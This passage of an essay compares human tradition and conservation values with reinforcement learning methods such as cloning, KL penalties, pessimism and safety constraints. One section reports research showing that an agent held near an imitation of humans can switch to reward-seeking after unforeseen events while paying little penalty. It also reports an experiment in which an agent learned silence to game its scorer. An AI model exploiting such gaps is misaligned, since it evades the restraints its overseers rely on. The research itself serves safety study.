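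People even copy steps that look useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) studied this at Edinburgh Zoo with a transparent puzzle box disguised as one of the games for visitors. An experimenter posing as a visitor moved the bolts on top of the box and poked a stick through the hole behind them, where it hit a false ceiling. Anyone could see that this achieved nothing. She then opened a door at the front, fished out a note with the stick, laughed at it, put everything back and moved on. The researchers watched what the real visitor beside her did next.

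Of the 100 visitors who had seen the demonstration, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps. Of the 121 who had not seen it, 18 did. Whiten and colleagues found no significant difference between younger children, older children and adults. They counted only people who got the note out. They also didn't assign visitors to the two groups entirely at random, because anyone who started on the box before the demonstration could begin joined the comparison group. Impatient people may be less inclined to copy, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 84 and 15 per cent.

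Nobody had asked the visitors to copy, and the woman had gone, so politeness is an unlikely explanation. They may have assumed that a step had a point even though they couldn't see it, which can be sensible. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, mention the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of manioc, a root crop that people prepare by inherited methods without knowing what several of the steps are for. Some varieties release cyanide unless they are prepared properly, so leaving out the steps that seemed pointless could slowly poison a family. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, theorists of cultural evolution think unselective copying also lets children pick up conventions and rituals they could hardly work out alone.

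There is less evidence about rituals. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that most studies use a puzzle box with a visible reward, whereas many cultural and religious practices have no visible result. Researchers also tend to score only whether a child performed an action, not how precisely, how often or in what order, all of which can matter in a prayer. Psychologists have therefore shown that people copy useless steps on the way to something useful, but much less about customs whose results nobody can check, which are a large part of what Schwartz means by tradition.

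### Learning to repeat the record

Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, is a simpler kind of copying. In symbols, training minimises

−average of log π(a | s)

over the recorded pairs of state *s* and action *a*, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes *a* in *s*. If doctors gave drug A to 90 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other ten, the best policy by this measure prescribes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

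Rewards don't appear in the formula, so deleting every patient's outcome from the record would not change the cloned policy. It can still be a good policy. If the doctors preferred A for a sound reason they never wrote down, the clone's patients benefit from it anyway, much as Burke's citizens benefit from the reasons behind their prejudices.

An extremely pessimistic agent behaves much like one trained by cloning. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, as the designer increases the penalty for limited evidence, average rewards matter less, until the agent picks whichever option has the most trials. In the earlier slot-machine example, A had 100 trials, B had four and C had one. With a penalty of 2/√*n*, the agent would choose A even if A had averaged only 0.10 against B's 0.70.

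Always choosing the most common action is recognisably traditional. Burke wrote that he and his countrymen cherished their prejudices more the longer they had lasted and the more generally they had prevailed, which amounts to ranking practices by number of trials. This rule differs slightly from behaviour cloning, because a cloned policy would still choose B and C now and then.

Picking the most common option can also work very well if the best option makes up more than half of the record. The rule's expected shortfall then shrinks exponentially as the record grows, while the guaranteed limit on ordinary pessimism's shortfall shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the record's length. For example, if the best option accounts for 60 per cent of choices on average, the chance that it is not the most common in a record of 500 is below 1 in 25,000. If the best option makes up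 less than half, the rule can fail completely, and a longer record makes the failure more certain.

### Charging for departures

Many practical methods lie between copying the record and chasing the highest estimate. They allow the new policy to depart from a reference policy, which is usually the behaviour policy or a clone of it, but they charge for the departure. The designer looks for the policy π that maximises

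Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

The first sum is the average estimated value of the actions that π takes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy π_ref, which is zero when the two policies match. The penalty weight β sets how much each unit of divergence counts against the policy.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. This means that Q(a) − β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) has to be equal for all the actions that π takes, and rearranging gives

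π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts with its share under the reference policy, and its estimated value then multiplies that share.

Suppose the reference policy takes a common action, worth 0, with probability 0.9 and a rare action, worth 1, with probability 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1, the rare action's score becomes 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, while the common action's score stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total gives the rare action a probability of 0.23. With a penalty weight of 0.25, its score becomes 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46, and its probability rises to 0.86.

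A very large weight reproduces the reference policy, and as the weight approaches zero the policy becomes greedy. Cloning and exploitation are therefore opposite ends of one scale, which is another reason not to treat tradition as a form of exploitation. But as in conservative Q-learning, the formula does not include the number of trials, so it has no counterpart to Burke's respect for age.

The formula resembles Hayek's process if each generation uses the previous generation's policy as its reference. With a weight of 1, the probability of the rare but better action rises from 0.10 to 0.23, then 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86. Four cautious generations therefore reach the same probability as a single generation with a weight of 0.25. Under plain cloning, the probability would stay at 0.10. A better practice can therefore take over a population even though nobody departs far from what their parents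 did.

The formula can't introduce new actions. An action that the reference policy never takes has a share of zero, and it stays at zero however high its value and however many generations pass. Hayek's account needs rule-breakers for the same reason. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) raises a practical version of this complaint, that offline methods which hold a policy close to past behaviour or penalise unrecorded actions confine it tightly to what the data cover.

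### Unfamiliar situations

That confinement is attractive for safety. If a trusted person would never do something disastrous, a policy with a finite KL penalty towards that person will never do it either. But the designer usually has only a model trained to imitate the person, not the person's true policy. Developers of language models, for example, first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers, often with a KL penalty towards the original model.

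Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that penalising a policy for departing from an imitator can fail. Suppose people would never do X, but the imitator's training data contain nothing like the present situation, and it gives X a probability of 1 per cent. A policy that does X 1 per cent of the time incurs no penalty, though its penalty would be infinite if measured against the people themselves. A policy that always does X incurs a penalty of only log 100 (about 4.6) times the penalty weight.

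The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable account of how its demonstrators behave and gives more weight to accounts with shorter programs. For each account, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. If this change makes the program 20 bits longer, the second account starts with about a millionth of the first's weight. It keeps that proportion until the event happens, because the two make identical predictions. After the event, an agent can switch to maximising reward indefinitely while its total divergence from the imitator stays at or below about 14 nats.

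Training the imitator on more human behaviour barely helps. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but their number falls extremely slowly. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof used a similar switch to make an agent hold back from first-time events, whereas here the switch lets the agent seek reward with little penalty after such an event.

Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model called Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, and rewarded it based on how positive an automatic scorer rated the student's replies, from 0 to 1. They capped the agent's total divergence from the original model at either 10 or 20 units per conversation. With a cap of 10, the agent can always do something that the original model would do in only about one of every 22,000 conversations.

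When divergence from the original model was capped at 20, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides were silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent with almost no further divergence. With a cap of 10, the agent fell silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's as better than the trained agents' in 89 per cent of cases at the higher cap and 85 per cent at the lower.

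A silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test the part of the argument that says the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple. But it does show that a policy can stay statistically close to an imitation of people while doing something people hardly ever do. Human traditions have a similar weakness, because someone who wants to get round a custom can look for a case nobody foresaw and argue that nothing forbids it.

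Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do" by making the imitator pessimistic. It would keep every reasonably probable account of how the demonstrators behave and give each action the lowest probability that any of those accounts gives it. Suppose one account gives X a probability of 0.3 and Y 0.7, while another gives X 0 and Y 1. The imitator then gives X 0 and Y 0.7, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true account is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so a penalty for departing from the imitator is at least as strict as one for departing from the demonstrators.

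This agent would need people available to help, although the probability that it asks them falls towards zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently, and keeping close to human behaviour could also limit how far the agent surpasses it. Still, the method resembles tradition more closely than plain cloning does, because religious people often ask a priest or a scholar about questions their scriptures don't address, rather than assuming that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed.

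### When deference is unnecessary

Burke argues for deference because individual judgement is weak. If people could judge new options reliably, they would have less reason to stay close to old ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in language models.

The argument starts from the usual method of training a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model overrates some bad answers, and without a restraint the language model learns to give them. Developers ordinarily use a KL penalty to prevent this.

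Xu and colleagues instead made the reward model itself cautious. They repeatedly sampled 64 answers to a question, picked the one with the highest score, and trained the reward model to lower the scores of these top answers relative to ordinary ones. They also trained it to predict the human preferences in the data, which kept it from lowering every score. They then trained a small language model to write summaries. Another model compared these with summaries written by people and chose the machine's version in the following percentages of cases.

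| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Removing the KL penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but helped with the pessimistic one, where the resulting policy was about ten times as far from the reference policy as the penalised one. The penalty had been excluding good policies because they were unusual. The best result beat the standard method by only 0.6 points, in one task with a billion-parameter model, so it doesn't justify abandoning KL penalties everywhere. But it does suggest that the penalty makes up for a reward model's poor handling of unfamiliar answers, and limits the policy unnecessarily once the reward model handles them well.

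Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made different choices about the penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models used one. DeepSeek kept it in the training method it published for R1 in January 2025. Two months later, a ByteDance team dropped it from its DAPO method, arguing that a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. The penalty also has less to guard against when a program checks mathematical answers and there is no learned reward model. Companies with the strongest closed models seldom disclose such details, so it's unclear how common either choice is now.

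### Teaching, interpretation and revision

The comparison is weakest in how behaviour passes from one generation to the next. If nine in ten families in a village bury their dead and one in ten cremates them, a policy cloned from the village's records will bury nine times in ten and cremate the rest. But each family has its own custom and regards it as the right one. If the engineer added each family's identity to the records, the clone would separate the two customs, but it would still only assign departures a low probability, without classing them as mistakes. O'Madagain and Tomasello note that children who over-imitate, by contrast, sometimes insist that an action *must* be done the way they learned it.

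Teachers also choose what to pass on. A grandmother teaching a recipe doesn't teach her failed versions as often as she made them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies of culture, reports that practices can improve without accurate causal understanding as long as people copy selectively from successful solutions. The students in Lille could copy this way because they saw the speed of each inherited wheel. An engineer can get part of this effect by cloning only the successful part of a record, or by using the KL formula, which raises the share of whatever seems to work. Both methods need the rewards, which plain cloning ignores.

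O'Madagain and Tomasello put more weight on reasons. They imagine an apprentice who learns to wrap an arrow in sinew just below its stone tip. The wrapping looks as if it holds the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. If the apprentice moves somewhere without sinew and has misunderstood the purpose, she may use a copper ring, which will hold the tip but let the shaft split on the first impact. If her teacher had explained the reason, she would have chosen something that strengthens the shaft, such as a cloth wrap. Once people can state a rule and the reason for it, they can also argue about both, and the next generation inherits the corrected version. The designer of a cloned policy can change the record and train it again, but the policy contains no stated rule to correct and no explanation of what the old behaviour was for.

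This argument rests on plausible cases, and the wheel experiment gives it only mixed support. In a second set of 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two relevant factors tried a narrower range of wheels and understood the other factor less well. An inherited explanation can evidently hold people back as much as an inherited habit. But the track and the weights stayed the same throughout the experiment, while the apprentice needs to know the reason for her practice only because she has run out of sinew. Researchers could test this by changing the track halfway down a chain and comparing how quickly chains with and without written theories recover.

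## Safety limits kept separate from reward

Pessimistic algorithms and KL penalties put caution on the same scale as reward, so a high enough estimated reward can usually outweigh it. People often treat safety differently. A nurse who checks every patient for allergies before giving a drug wouldn't normally skip the check for a bonus, and she would keep checking even if she knew exactly how rarely it mattered. On this view, security works more like a limit on harm than a low estimate of reward, and the limit stays the same when the possible reward rises or the odds become known.

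### Limits and prices

Engineers express such a limit as a constrained decision process, in which each action brings a cost as well as a reward. "Cost" means whatever the designer wants to restrict, such as collisions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ.

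V_r(π) is the average total reward per episode (one attempt at the task) under policy π, and V_c(π) is the average total cost per episode. The designer chooses the limit τ.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The agent maximises

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − τ),

and the algorithm keeps adjusting λ. It raises λ while the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under.

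Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and average damage of 4, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and average damage of 1. If average damage may not exceed 2, the best policy is to take the fast route one day in three. The multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of damage that makes the two routes equally attractive, is 4/3. If customers start paying ten times as much, the rewards become 100 and 60. The multiplier rises to about 13.3, and the robot still takes the fast route one day in three. A robot with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of damage, instead of a limit, would take the slow route every day at the old rates and the fast route every day at the new ones.

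The limit explains why a bonus wouldn't sway the nurse, but in other ways it fits people poorly. If both routes did less damage than the limit allows, the multiplier would fall to zero and damage would no longer affect the robot's choice, whereas people who value security usually still prefer less danger to more. Researchers who study values also tend to describe something closer to a trade-off than a limit. Levontin and Bardi give the example of an employee whose boss makes an unreasonable request. The employee can comply, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction, and the choice depends on how highly the employee ranks each value.

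Conformity may fit the model better than security does, because somebody else sets the limit. If that person changes it, the agent's behaviour soon changes too, much as it would for someone who values conformity in Schwartz's theory.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent that doesn't yet know which actions are harmful has to learn this without breaking the limit. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, accounts for the agent's uncertainty about an action by adding a bonus to the action's estimated reward and a penalty to its estimated harm. Both are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action.

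The designer must supply a starting policy whose average cost, c₀, is known to be below the limit, τ. The agent follows this policy until its pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. From then on, before each episode, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. It updates its estimates after each episode.

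To illustrate, suppose the three options in the earlier slot-machine example also do damage, and each has averaged 0.10 so far. The limit is 0.40, and the bonus and the penalty are both 0.5/√*n*.

| Option | Trials | Mean reward | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

C looks most promising but could be too harmful to choose every time. The agent does best by choosing B four times in five and C once in five, which brings the pessimistic damage to exactly 0.40. It never chooses A, which the pessimistic agent in the earlier example always chose, even though it treats uncertainty about damage just as pessimistically.

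Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, every policy the agent uses, even while learning, has a true average cost within the limit. The total reward the agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound on the total loss is larger when the starting policy's cost is closer to the limit, because the agent then has less room to experiment.

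The proof also requires a large reward bonus for novelty. The bonus is 1 + 4H/(τ − c₀) times the cost penalty, where H is the number of steps in an episode, τ is the cost limit and c₀ is the starting cost. With ten steps, a limit of 5 and a starting cost of 1, the bonus is 11 times the penalty.

Even that may not lead to enough exploration in practice. When Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP for *DOPE*, it kept to its starting policy for very long periods because its pessimism about cost discouraged exploration. Their own algorithm adds optimism about how the environment works, by planning as though the agent's actions will lead to the most favourable states that the evidence allows. In one test, a device streaming video had to avoid running out of data while using a fast connection no more than half the time on average. The new algorithm stayed within the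 limit and left its starting policy much sooner than OptPess-LP. An algorithm with no pessimism about cost learned fastest but repeatedly broke the limit.

During its long first phase, OptPess-LP would look like a traditionalist, because it repeats a policy it was given and tries nothing else. But it has a large bonus for novelty, and it keeps to that policy only until it can show that something new is safe. So an observer can't infer that an agent or a person dislikes novelty just because they stick to what is familiar.

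### Exploring where there is a way back

An older approach restricts exploration without asking the designer to put a number on each harm. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most exploration methods assume an agent can recover from any mistake, but a crashed helicopter can't. It also notes that a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift back up.

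Their agent may explore only if it could return to its starting point, with at least a chosen probability, when recalled at a random moment. A way back must exist, and the agent must have enough information to find it. If one of two paths home is a dead end and the agent's observations don't show which, the trip counts as risky. The agent can often get the missing information from a distance. In one simulation it at first rejected a move, saw more of the map from elsewhere, and then made the move safely.

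Moldovan and Abbeel tested the rule on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. They used the drop in its uncertainty about ground height to measure how much it learned.

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

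Without a requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Stricter requirements made it explore less, but even under the strictest one in the table, it learned more than twice as much as it did with none. The exact figures depend on this terrain and its crater, but adding the requirement also increased the share of squares the agent explored in randomly generated grids.

Security and openness support each other here, because keeping a way back lets the agent explore further. People often do the same, for instance by taking a leave of absence, rather than resigning, to try another job. A reformer who shared Burke's worries about pulling down institutions could try a new law in one town first, or give it an expiry date.

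### Limits that stop an agent from learning

A limit on average harm allows rare disasters if most episodes go well. Some designers therefore limit the average harm in the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents with this stricter limit can explore too little to find a solution that meets it.

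In their maze, a short path to the goal has a cost of 20 if a guard is there and 2 otherwise. A longer path always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short path's average cost is 4.7, so an agent that limits only the average takes it. An agent that limits the worst 5 per cent of episodes should take the long path. An established algorithm of this kind found the long path in only 60 per cent of training runs, and in 30 per cent when the chance of a guard was 10 per cent. The rest of the time it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think that it overestimated the long path's cost and never explored enough to correct the error.

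They changed how the agent explores during training. It now chooses actions by

optimistic reward − λ̄ × optimistic cost,

where λ̄ is the usual multiplier, lowered when the estimated cost is under the limit and raised when it is over. The agent trains several value estimates separately and treats disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. Where they disagree, it assumes a higher reward and a *lower* cost than their average. Success rose to 100 per cent with the likelier guard and 80 per cent with the other. There were only ten runs in each condition, but the gains are large.

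This optimism about cost is the opposite of Liu and colleagues' pessimism, and the agent may break the limit during training. McCarthy and colleagues aim only for a policy that is safe once training ends. That may be enough for a designer working in a simulator. People can't practise safely for most serious dangers, which is a reason to expect human caution to be more like Liu and colleagues' pessimism.

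### A fear system alongside reward

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, propose that people also keep harm separate from reward, by means of fear. Their model has two learning systems. One learns the value of each action, Q(s, a), from rewards and punishments together. The other learns only from punishments and estimates the future pain to expect in each state, V_p(s). For an action that withdraws from danger, the agent's inclination is

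(1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s),

and for any other action it is (1 − ω)Q(s, a). The fear weight ω lies between 0 and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the strongest inclination, with some randomness.

If we ignore that randomness, the agent approaches something only if approaching beats withdrawing by more than ω/(1 − ω) times the expected pain. If the expected pain is 0.5, the advantage must exceed about 0.06 when ω is 0.1, 0.5 when ω is 0.5, and 4.5 when ω is 0.9.

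In the flexible version, ω depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result at 1. Fear therefore has the most influence when the agent's recent predictions have been poor.

Mahajan and colleagues compared fixed and flexible weights in a small grid with a goal worth 1 and painful squares worth −0.1. Each agent had 1,000 episodes, and one move in ten did not go as intended. Agents with a fixed weight of 0.1 or 0.5 had less total pain than an agent without fear but needed more steps to reach the goal. The weight of 0.5 reduced pain more than the weight of 0.1. An agent with a weight of 0.9 did badly on both pain and steps, because it avoided pain so strongly that it stopped pursuing the goal and kept wandering. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with a weight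 of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 rather than zero because its moves never became fully predictable.

The researchers tuned the flexible agent's settings separately for each grid, so they claim only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and speed.

A second simulation used fixed fear weights in a T-shaped maze. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1, and the right arm led to a reward of 1 beyond a painful patch that did at least 0.5 of harm. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. Agents with higher fear weights went right less often and so learned less about the large reward. Mahajan and colleagues describe fear as a memory of punishment that later rewards can't erase, whereas in a single value estimate a large enough reward cancels the pain.

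They also say that their model can be seen as a kind of constrained decision process in which fear keeps violations low, but the formula contains no limit. A reward advantage of more than 4.5 would outweigh an expected pain of 0.5 even at a weight of 0.9. The model is better described as applying a penalty for harm that rises when the world is surprising, whereas in a constrained process the penalty rises when harm exceeds the limit.

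The model also has no fear of novelty. In the simulations, expected pain and the running average of errors both start at zero, so an agent in an unfamiliar place is not afraid until something surprises or hurts it. An agent that knows a dangerous place perfectly well will still keep some fear of it if outcomes there remain random. By contrast, the penalties in pessimistic value estimates are high in unfamiliar places and shrink as the agent learns about them, even if outcomes there remain random.

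### The jellyfish experiment

Mahajan and colleagues then tested whether people's fear is flexible in this way. In virtual reality, 28 healthy adults met 240 jellyfish in four colours. They had to touch each one or pull their hand back, and might then receive a painful electric shock. Touching avoided a shock 80 per cent of the time with one colour, and withdrawing did so equally often with another. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours carried a 50 per cent chance of a shock whatever the person did. After that, touching became the right response to one of them and withdrawing to the other.

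People learned the task, receiving 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from guessing and about 66 from perfect choices. If fear biases people towards withdrawing, they should sometimes have withdrawn when touching was right, and taken longer to touch than to withdraw. Both effects should have weakened as the outcomes became more predictable.

The direct measures of these effects showed nothing statistically significant. The researchers' evidence comes from fitting four mathematical models to the choices. The first had only ordinary learning, the second added a constant leaning towards touching or withdrawing, the third added a fixed fear weight, and the fourth made that weight flexible. The flexible model scored best on a standard estimate of how well a model would predict new data, and it also did best when the researchers added reaction times. The largest improvement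 came from adding the constant leaning, which for most people was towards touching, and the next largest came from making the fear weight flexible.

Among the four models tested, this result favours a changing bias over a constant one, but it doesn't show that surprise caused the change. Uncertainty only fell during the session, so growing familiarity with the equipment or the shocks could have produced a similar decline. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a version of the experiment in which two colours became less predictable halfway through would help to separate these explanations, and that one learning system with a stronger response to punishment might behave the same way. Recordings of brain activity and skin conductance might have given independent evidence of fear, but movement and noise made them unusable.

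The experiment therefore modestly supports flexible fear but offers little support for a separate fear system. It provides no evidence of a limit on harm, because participants couldn't accept shocks in exchange for a reward. The researchers didn't measure participants' values either, so a link with security remains a conjecture.

### Whether caution and openness form one scale or two

In the slot-machine example, a single index sets both caution and curiosity, so raising one lowers the other. An agent like Liu and colleagues' has separate settings for the size of its reward bonus and the strictness of its limit, so a designer can increase both. Schwartz's theory also allows people to value both openness and conservation, but studies of individual value profiles would be needed to determine how many people value both highly.

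In *Balancing novelty and familiarity*, Blomstervik, Olsen and Tudoran (2026) asked 498 American adults about their openness and conservation values and what they like on holiday. They used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, which produced four profiles. The table uses the researchers' labels for the profiles and shows average preferences on a seven-point scale.

| Profile | Share of sample | Liking for novelty | Liking for familiarity |
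|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition-focused | 42% | 5.89 | 4.71 |
| Stimulation-focused | 20% | 6.59 | 3.87 |
| Strong (high on both) | 21% | 6.61 | 4.61 |
| Weak (low on both) | 17% | 5.34 | 4.41 |

The "strong" group rated tradition, conformity and security higher than any other group did, but liked novelty as much as the stimulation-focused group. Across the whole sample, liking for novelty and liking for familiarity were only weakly related. We would expect these results if openness and caution were separate settings. However, holidays are a favourable case for this idea because people expect to come home afterwards, and even an agent that explores only where return is possible would explore under that condition.

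The result also depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers. They compared each person with the rest of the sample, without the usual correction for that person's own average answer. Suppose one person rates openness and conservation at 8 out of 9 and another rates both at 4. Compared with the sample, the first scores high on both values and the second scores low. After subtracting each person's own average, they both score zero on each value and no longer fall into separate "strong" and "weak" groups.

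Subtracting each person's average score also creates some opposition between values by arithmetic alone. If a questionnaire covered only openness and conservation, a person's score on one could be above their average only if the other was below it, so the two would be perfectly opposed whatever people felt. Blomstervik and colleagues asked about only these two groups of values, so the usual correction would have guaranteed the traditional result that they are opposed. With four unrelated groups of values that varied equally, the correction would produce a correlation of about −0.33 between every pair.

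Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, used corrected scores from 104 countries and found that openness and conservation were negatively related. The correction can't explain the whole pattern, because it would make the relation between every pair of values more negative, and some pairs, such as conservation and self-transcendence, were mostly positively related. But in most countries the main division was between values that concern oneself and values that concern other people. Openness and conservation may therefore conflict partly because independence conflicts with social obligations, which a lone agent weighing novelty against harm doesn't have.

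Researchers disagree about the correction. Its defenders, including Levontin and Bardi, argue that when values conflict, what matters is how a person ranks them. But Borg and Bardi show that a person's average rating can also be meaningful, and *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* cites their finding that a higher average goes with higher well-being. The preprint *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (Rudnev, 2021) uses a simulation to compare corrected and uncorrected scores. It reports that either kind can mislead, and that the correction tends to increase bias when the underlying values are positively related.

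A habit of agreeing with everything could explain part of the "strong" profile, but probably not all of it. If it did, people with that profile should also have rated familiar holidays highest, but the tradition-focused group rated them slightly higher.

Corrected scores indicate which value a person is likely to choose when they can't have both, while uncorrected scores indicate, less reliably, how much the person wants each. Someone who used corrected scores to compare agents would find an opposition even if the agents' bonus and limit were set independently, because an agent with a large bonus and a strict limit would look the same as one with a small bonus and a loose limit. The negative correlation in surveys is therefore consistent with either one scale or two.

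### Which designs would dislike novelty

The designs differ most clearly in how they treat something new that the agent knows to be harmless, such as an unfamiliar piece of music.

| Design | New but known to be harmless | New and possibly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value estimates | Avoids | Avoids |
| Reward bonus with a pessimistic cost limit | Seeks | Tries only as far as the limit allows |
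| Exploration only where return is possible | Seeks | Seeks if there is a likely way back |
| Flexible fear system | Neither seeks nor avoids | Avoids only after pain |

Only the first design discourages novelty in general, because it marks down whatever is poorly known, including unknown pleasures. A policy held close to recorded behaviour would similarly discourage rare actions, whether or not they can do harm. A designer could also make a fear system discourage novelty by giving every new state a high expected pain from the start. Mahajan and colleagues mention evidence that mouse brains contain something like this. In a constrained agent, a very heavy penalty on unknown costs would have the same effect while it lasted, as happened when OptPess-LP stayed on its starting policy for a long time.

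A limit on harm is therefore a reasonable model of security but a poor one of conservation values as a whole. Blomstervik and colleagues' results are consistent with this. People who love novelty seem to give up much more of their attachment to custom than of their wish to be safe. The study's stimulation-focused group scored 2.08 points below the sample average on tradition but only 0.73 below it on security. Some of that gap may arise because people differ more about tradition in general, but profile membership also accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in tradition and only 31 per cent in security.

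## The case that conservation values differ in kind

The algorithms described so far are cautious as a means to reward or safety, but a person who keeps a custom may want only to keep it. If so, no adjustment to a penalty would turn an algorithm's caution into a conservation value, even if the two produced similar behavior.

### Goals and corrections

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that guide people's lives. He describes them as beliefs bound up with emotion, which people use as standards for judging actions, policies, events and one another. The penalty in pessimistic value iteration corrects an estimate and is not a goal. Similarly, a cook who doesn't trust her kitchen scale might subtract ten grams from its reading, which changes how much flour she uses but not what she wants to bake.

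To see whether this difference matters, suppose the agent learns everything there is to know. In the slot-machine example, the pessimistic agent preferred A, which had averaged 0.60 over 100 trials, to B, which had averaged 0.70 over four. If B keeps up its average, the agent switches to B once B has been tried twelve times. After a million trials of each option, the penalty is only 0.0005, so the agent is effectively greedy.

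Suppose a family that has always fasted on certain days learns beyond doubt that giving up the fast would leave everyone healthier and just as close to one another. Some families would stop. Others would continue without thinking they had overlooked anything, because they never kept the fast for its effects. Since they know what would happen if they stopped, their attachment to the custom can't be a penalty for uncertainty.

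A designer could reply by writing the fast into the reward. A fully informed agent would then keep the fast too, but it would be exploiting what it knows rather than acting cautiously. The test therefore shows that some conservation values aren't corrections for missing evidence, but not that an artificial agent couldn't have them.

Some algorithmic caution also remains under full information. Take the earlier agent with a KL penalty of weight 1, whose reference policy chose the better of two actions one time in ten. Even if its value estimates are exactly right, the agent chooses the better action only 23 per cent of the time. The designer may have added the penalty to guard against bad estimates, but the formula doesn't include that purpose. It counts departure from the reference policy against a policy, just as it does low reward. The agent still differs from the family because the penalty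 protects everything in the reference policy alike, including slips and bad habits, while the family can choose what to preserve, for example by keeping its fast but changing its doctor.

Nobody can run this test on people, because researchers can't reveal what would happen if a country gave up marriage the way they can reveal the odds of a gamble. A person who says they would keep a custom whatever the facts may not fully believe the facts they have been asked to imagine. They may suspect, as Burke did, that the custom has some benefit nobody has identified. Or they may keep it because they are slow to change, which can itself be a result of learning.

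The argument seems weaker for security than for tradition. People generally come to care more about values they can easily pursue and less about those that circumstances block. Schwartz reports the reverse for security and power, with hardship and upheaval making people value security more and safety and comfort making them value it less. The multiplier in a constrained decision process behaves similarly, rising while damage is over the limit and falling while it is under. Conformity follows the general rule, since people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less. So people seem to treat security partly as a means and care less about it once they have enough, even though Schwartz counts it as a goal like the others.

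### Cherishing what already exists

A person might also decline an improvement because it would destroy something worth keeping. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. (He is not the computer scientist Cohen who works on pessimistic agents.) His examples included the old-fashioned traditions of All Souls, his Oxford college.

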